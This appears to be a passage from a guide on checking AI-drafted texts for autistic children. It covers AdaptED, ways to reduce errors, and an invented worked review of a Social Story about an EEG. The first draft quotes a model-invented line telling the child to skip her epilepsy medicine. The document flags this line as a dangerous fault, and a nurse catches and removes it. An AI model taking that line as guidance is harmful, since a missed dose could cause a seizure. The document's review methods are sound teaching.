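Sometimes a child's response reveals a fault that everyone else missed, as with the child who didn't want to feel "homesick". It can also show that a story has no effect. One practitioner who advised on AdaptED's design said that pupils may have "actually good comprehension on these" and can explain what they should do, "but then they don't do it". So a correct answer to a question about the story is weak evidence that the story has helped.

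AdaptED lets the adult record a comprehension score, notes on each reading and a score from 0 to 100 for the child's behaviour. Practitioners found the behaviour score hard to use because, in their work, a behaviour is usually either present or absent. One suggested asking instead whether the behaviour had decreased since the child read the story. That question is easier to answer, but an adult who hopes the story worked may say yes too quickly. Counting how often the behaviour occurs in the week before the first reading, and again afterwards, would be more reliable.

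Even when a behavior really does decrease, the child may be worse off. For example, a girl might stop flapping her hands but be more distressed in class. Adults should therefore keep a separate record of signs of distress, such as a child asking the same worried question every night.

For some texts, the child's response comes too late to serve as a check. Someone should check the dose in a medicine leaflet before a child is given it. It may take months to become clear that an IEP goal is unsuitable, and by then the pupil has lost much of the school year.

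### Asking first, writing less and recording edits

Every check misses some faults, so it makes sense to reduce the number of faults before texts reach reviewers. Three ways of doing this come up repeatedly in this field, but no study described here has compared them.

| Remedy | What it could improve | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the child's details before writing | Fewer guesses about the child and her surroundings | Wrong details from the adult, and medical errors | More typing, and more private information in the tool |
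| Produce an outline instead of finished prose | Guesses are easier to spot, because the adult has to write the sentences | An unsuitable aim, if the adult accepts the outline | Much of the time saved |
| Keep a record of edits | The school can see which faults keep coming back | Faults that nobody noticed | A little time, and a risk of empty paperwork |

Asking the adult for details before generating a story could have prevented several of the faults that practitioners found in AdaptED's stories. Enkhjargal and colleagues suggest saving the answers in the pupil's profile so that the adult doesn't have to retype them for every story. The form should also ask what the text is meant to achieve for the child, because without that information, better details may only make an unsuitable story more convincing.

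The Georgetown students proposed outlines for education plans. With an outline, a teacher has to go back to the pupil's records. Outlines are less helpful to a parent who finds writing difficult or is working in a second language, because she most needs finished sentences. For health information, a leaflet that a clinic has already approved is a better starting point than an outline or a new draft.

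A record of teachers' edits to drafts can help a school prevent repeated mistakes. For example, if teachers keep deleting "must", the school can change the shared prompt. A record with no edits is harder to interpret, because the draft may have been perfect or nobody may have read it. Rewarding teachers for making edits would only encourage trivial changes. It would be more useful to have reviewers write down what they checked and which document they checked it against.

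The software could also make the adult think before seeing the draft. Enkhjargal and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which designs that forced people to think for themselves reduced their over-reliance on an AI's suggestions. But people liked those designs least, so a company might be reluctant to add them. For a Social Story, the software could ask the parent to type the one thing her child most needs to know, then show that sentence beside the draft.

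### A worked review

In this invented example, Ellie is an autistic eight-year-old with epilepsy who speaks very little. Next week she is having an EEG, a test that records the brain's electrical activity through small discs on the head. Her father asks a model for a Social Story and gets this draft:

> **Ellie's EEG**
> 1. On Tuesday I will go to the hospital.
> 2. Nurse Sarah will put small discs on my head.
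> 3. The discs listen to my brain.
> 4. I will not take my epilepsy medicine that morning.
> 5. I must keep still the whole time.
> 6. Then I will get a sticker.

Sentence 4 is the most dangerous. The prompt contained nothing about stopping medicine, and a missed dose could cause a seizure. But the sentence is polite and easy to read, and it sounds like an ordinary hospital instruction.

| Who or what checks | What they look for | What they find |
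|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter | Offensive language | Nothing |
| Word search | "You", "must" and "shouldn't" | "Must" in sentence 5 |
| Model judge | Gray's rules | Discs can't listen, so sentence 3 isn't literally true |
| Nurse at the EEG clinic | Medical facts and what will happen on the day | Ellie should take her medicine as usual, nobody called Sarah works there, and Ellie can move during breaks |
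| Ellie's father | Whether the story fits Ellie | It leaves out the sticky paste, which she will hate, and promises a sticker that she may not get |

The nurse sends Ellie's father written instructions about the medicine, and he takes the subject out of the story, because giving the medicine is his job. He then rewrites the rest:

> **My EEG**
> 1. On Tuesday, Dad and I are going to the hospital.
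> 2. A person who works there will put small discs on my head.
> 3. Paste holds the discs on. It feels cold and sticky.
> 4. Wires join the discs to a computer, and the computer draws wavy lines.
> 5. The lines are clearer when my head is still.
> 6. I can try to hold my rabbit while the computer draws.
> 7. Warm water washes the paste away.

The nurse reads the new version as well, since a correction can introduce a new mistake. Then Ellie and her father read it together. On the second evening, she pushes the tablet away when he reads the sentence about the paste. He keeps the sentence because the paste will be sticky and she would otherwise first learn this at the hospital. The next day he asks the clinic for a small pot of it so that Ellie can touch it at home, and adds "hates sticky things, try them first" to the notes for her next story.
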